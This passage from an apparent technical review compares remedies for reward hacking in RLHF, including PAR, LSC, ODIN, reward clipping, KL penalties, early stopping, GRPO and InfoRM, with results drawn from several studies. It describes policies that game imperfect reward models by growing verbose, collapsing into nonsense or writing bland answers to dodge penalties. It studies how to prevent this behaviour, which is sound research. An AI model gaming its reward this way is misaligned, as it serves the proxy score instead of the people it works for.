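The KL penalty is a better explanation. Fu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005, while Wang and colleagues used at least 0.02. The same coefficient can have different effects with different reward models, but both groups used the Bradley-Terry loss, which puts scores on a log-odds scale, so the coefficients are at least roughly comparable.

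How much this difference matters depends on where the reference lies. Suppose the 85th percentile of the SFT scores is 1.5 points above their average. A response 5 points above the average then has a centred score of 3.5 under LSC. For an improvement of one more point, the optimal policy multiplies the response's odds by the following factors:

| Transform | Reference | β | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
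| LSC | 85th percentile | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| LSC | 85th percentile | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| LSC | 85th percentile | 0.005 | 42 |
| PAR | Average SFT response | 0.005 | 2.3 |

With the weaker penalty, the flat part of the LSC curve is no longer flat enough. PAR depends less on the penalty, mainly because its reference is lower. Well above the reference, log σ(z) and σ(z) have almost the same slope, so LSC would also give a factor of 2.3 if its reference were the average SFT response. Comparing PAR with LSC therefore tests the choice of reference as well as the choice of curve.

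These factors describe the optimum, which a short run may not reach. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, which could also have contributed by exposing the critic to very negative rewards.

Error in estimating the reference is probably not the cause. Fu and colleagues use ten reference responses per prompt by default, instead of the original 64. With ten samples, the estimated percentile would typically be off by about 0.4 standard deviations, which adds noise but does not consistently shift the reference in one direction.

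The studies also used different judges, but both of Wang and colleagues' evaluators preferred LSC, and so did DeepSeek-V3 when it judged Fu and colleagues' final policies. Fu and colleagues deliberately made their test severe by tuning the hyperparameters so that the proxy reward would keep growing.

Most plausibly, LSC improves on raw scores under both conditions but still needs a KL penalty strong enough to stop the policy on the flat part of the curve. One could check this by repeating the Gemma2-2B run with a coefficient of 0.02, and separately with the average SFT response as the reference.

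### Why ODIN collapsed in a later test

ODIN's reward model has a quality head, on which the policy trains, and a length head. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of their scores, and a second loss separates them:

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

where r_Q and r_L are the two scores and corr is the correlation over the responses in a batch. This pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one. A third loss makes the two heads' weight vectors orthogonal.

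On test data from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, a rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. *ODIN* also gives the accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer or the shorter response:

| Preferred response | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
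| Shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN still chose the wrong response more than half the time when people preferred the shorter one. The correlation between reward and length covers responses to many prompts, so it can be close to zero even if the reward model tends to prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Some of that tendency may be legitimate, since longer answers often contain more useful detail.

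To compare the trained policies, Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran a large search over learning rates, KL coefficients and other settings. They evaluated up to three checkpoints from each run: at step 500, at the last step (702), and where the reward on evaluation prompts was highest. They plotted the highest win score at each response length. At lengths of at least 210 tokens, close to the SFT model's 220, policies trained with ODIN always scored higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model, with both PPO and ReMax. The students also preferred ODIN's responses, by a larger margin at greater lengths.

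Taking the highest of many noisy scores makes any method look better than it is, and the effect grows with the number of runs. This should have helped the baselines more than ODIN, because they were tuned over a larger search, which included reward clipping and a length penalty. ODIN's advantage at equal response length is therefore fairly credible.

In the one-epoch run by Fu and colleagues, however, ODIN's final policy won none of its AlpacaEval comparisons and scored 1.36 on MT-Bench. It also wrote the longest answers of all nine methods, averaging 3,672 in length, compared with 2,008 for the ordinary reward model and 899 for the SFT model. Yet its best checkpoint, from before the policy deteriorated, had a length-controlled win rate of 69.0% and an MT-Bench score of 5.06, the highest of the nine.

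The KL coefficient probably doesn't explain the difference this time, because the PPO search in *ODIN* included 0.005, although ODIN's scores may have had a different scale in the two studies. The choice of checkpoints explains more, because a collapsed policy never appears among the best checkpoints. The original evaluation therefore could not show how often ODIN runs ended badly.

The two papers also test protection against different failures. In *ODIN*, the selected policies trained on the ordinary reward model were wordier than necessary but kept their general abilities, scoring between 49.7% and 50.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, close to the SFT model's 49.8%. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, plain PPO ended up producing nonsense. A reward model that ignores length can still give nonsense a high score, so there is no particular reason to expect ODIN to prevent this.

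ODIN's answers may have become so long because its quality score was decorrelated from length only on the training data, which Fu and colleagues had limited to responses under 512 tokens. The decorrelation may not hold for a policy that writes far longer text. All their runs deducted 0.01 points per token beyond 300, so a 900-token answer lost 6 points, and the quality score must have risen enough to make up for this. Smaller reward models are also easier to exploit, and theirs had 2 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion in the original. Fu and colleagues may also have made an error in reimplementing ODIN, but several other methods collapsed just as completely in the same experiment.

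### Clipping, KL penalties and early stopping as baselines

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tested capping in *ODIN*, although they were proposing a different method. They clipped the reward to between −c and c. With PPO, a suitable c gave a higher win score at response lengths close to the SFT model's. With ReMax, moderate clipping helped, but c = 1 hindered learning. *ODIN* concludes that clipping needs careful tuning. One reason may be that the limits apply to uncentred scores, so the same c can be too strict for one prompt and too loose for another.

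These results are better than those of Fu and colleagues, whose clipped policy collapsed. This may be because Chen, Zhu and colleagues used fixed limits instead of ones that rise with the policy's scores.

Clipping also changed how much the KL penalty mattered. Without clipping, a larger KL coefficient in the *ODIN* experiments prevented excessive length but brought the policy closer to the SFT model and lowered its win score. With clipping, the coefficient had little effect near the SFT model's length. This result fits the earlier calculations for the optimal policy under a cap.

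A narrower clipping range for token probabilities in PPO raised the best win scores by around 2.5 points. With 300 prompts, the standard error of a single win score is about 4 to 6 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Reusing responses from slightly older versions of the policy made answers longer and did not help.

Neither test shows whether a more elaborate method beats a well-tuned KL penalty, though Wang and colleagues' comparison at equal KL divergence comes closest. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw score gave a higher win rate in longer runs. But their benchmark comparison uses 0.005 throughout. There the final PAR policy won 75.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the SFT model, against 0.37% for plain PPO, and it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain with a stronger penalty. Miao and colleagues included a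 KL baseline, and InfoRM without a KL penalty lost to it on safety prompts with two of the four models.

Early stopping is an even simpler baseline. In the runs by Fu and colleagues, plain PPO's best checkpoint reached a length-controlled win rate of 70.5%, about the same as every remedy they tested. They found this checkpoint by having DeepSeek-V3 judge the policy every tenth of an epoch on a test set limited to 256 examples. Where the judge is reliable and affordable to run this often, the remedies mainly make the choice of stopping point less critical. They could matter more where the judge is unreliable or too expensive to use often, but these experiments do not test that case.

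### Algorithms without a critic

Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they replaced PPO with GRPO, and they attribute this to GRPO's lack of a critic. But in the *ODIN* experiments, policies trained with ReMax against the ordinary reward model became verbose, although ReMax has no critic either. Most of these policies averaged more than 225 tokens per answer, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues tried additional KL coefficients to get shorter ones.

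The two observations are compatible if the critic causes the sudden collapse and errors in the reward model cause the verbosity. GRPO also differs from PPO in other ways, such as normalising rewards within each group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic. Since clipping also helped ReMax, at least part of the benefit of bounded rewards must come from something other than a steadier critic.

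### Shaping and a bottleneck together

Shaping and the information bottleneck address different faults, so a direct comparison would be valuable, but neither of the two main papers provides one. Fu and colleagues discuss InfoRM as related work but do not include it in their experiments. Miao and colleagues compare InfoRM with ensembles, WARM and KL penalties, none of which reshapes or caps the reward score.

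WARM offers an indirect link because both groups tested it. On AlpacaEval, the final policies of Fu and colleagues beat the SFT model on 75.4% of prompts with PAR and 63.2% with WARM. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for these win rates, PAR would beat WARM about 64% of the time. On AlpacaFarm instructions, InfoRM's win rate against WARM, with ties as half a win, was:

| Base model | InfoRM against WARM |
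|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% |
| Llama3-8B | 69% |

By this crude estimate, InfoRM and PAR improve on WARM by similar amounts. The models, prompts, judges and KL penalties all differ, so the estimate is no reason to prefer either method.

The two methods should also be easy to combine, since PAR can use scores from any reward model. Fu and colleagues describe PAR as independent of efforts to make reward models more robust, and Wang and colleagues say the same of LSC. The published combinations come from InfoRM's designers and instead pair a bottleneck with another constraint, such as a KL penalty, IBL or the energy-loss penalty.

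The scale of the scores is a practical difficulty because PAR and LSC treat σ(z) as the probability that people would prefer the response. Fu and colleagues found that, with the ordinary reward model, σ(z) tracked the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 up to about 0.8. They found no such agreement for WARM, ODIN or a reward model trained with a penalty on large scores. ODIN's mismatch is understandable because the Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of its two heads, but reinforcement learning uses only one of them.

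A bottleneck could cause a similar problem by pulling scores together. If the scores are half as far apart as they should be, a response that people would prefer to the reference 95% of the time appears to win only 81% of the time, and the curve flattens too late. A simple correction would be to multiply all score differences by a constant k, chosen so that σ(k · (r₁ − r₂)) fits held-out comparisons as well as possible. This scaling cannot correct scores for responses unlike those in the comparisons.

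*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. The paper uses "shaping" broadly, and its warning applies most clearly to added bonuses and penalties. For example, a policy can reduce the IBL penalty by writing bland answers. An increasing transformation such as PAR adds no such target for a single response, although it can still change which combination of responses is optimal across prompts.

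### Other rewards, larger models and use in practice

All four groups used Bradley-Terry reward models, and none trained a policy with more than 8 billion parameters. It is uncertain how far their results apply to much larger models. Larger reward models are harder to exploit, which would leave less hacking for the methods to prevent, but a more capable policy might find errors that a small one would miss.

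The results also do not transfer directly to rewards from a written rubric or from a language model that grades answers. A grade from 1 to 10 is already bounded, so a cap has an effect only if it is below 10. One can still centre the grades and apply a sigmoid, but a difference of two points no longer corresponds to a known probability of preference. An information bottleneck has to be part of training, so one cannot add it to a grader that works from a prompt alone.

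The simpler techniques are used in practice. According to *ODIN*, DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's open-source code for RLHF, clips rewards. OpenAI normalised the reward model's scores in its early RLHF work, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath with GRPO, which centres rewards within each group. The evidence for the more elaborate methods comes from research models. Wang and colleagues worked partly at Google, and *ODIN* has several authors from NVIDIA, but the two papers describe experiments with PaLM-2-XXS and Vicuna-7B and do not say that either company uses the methods in its products.
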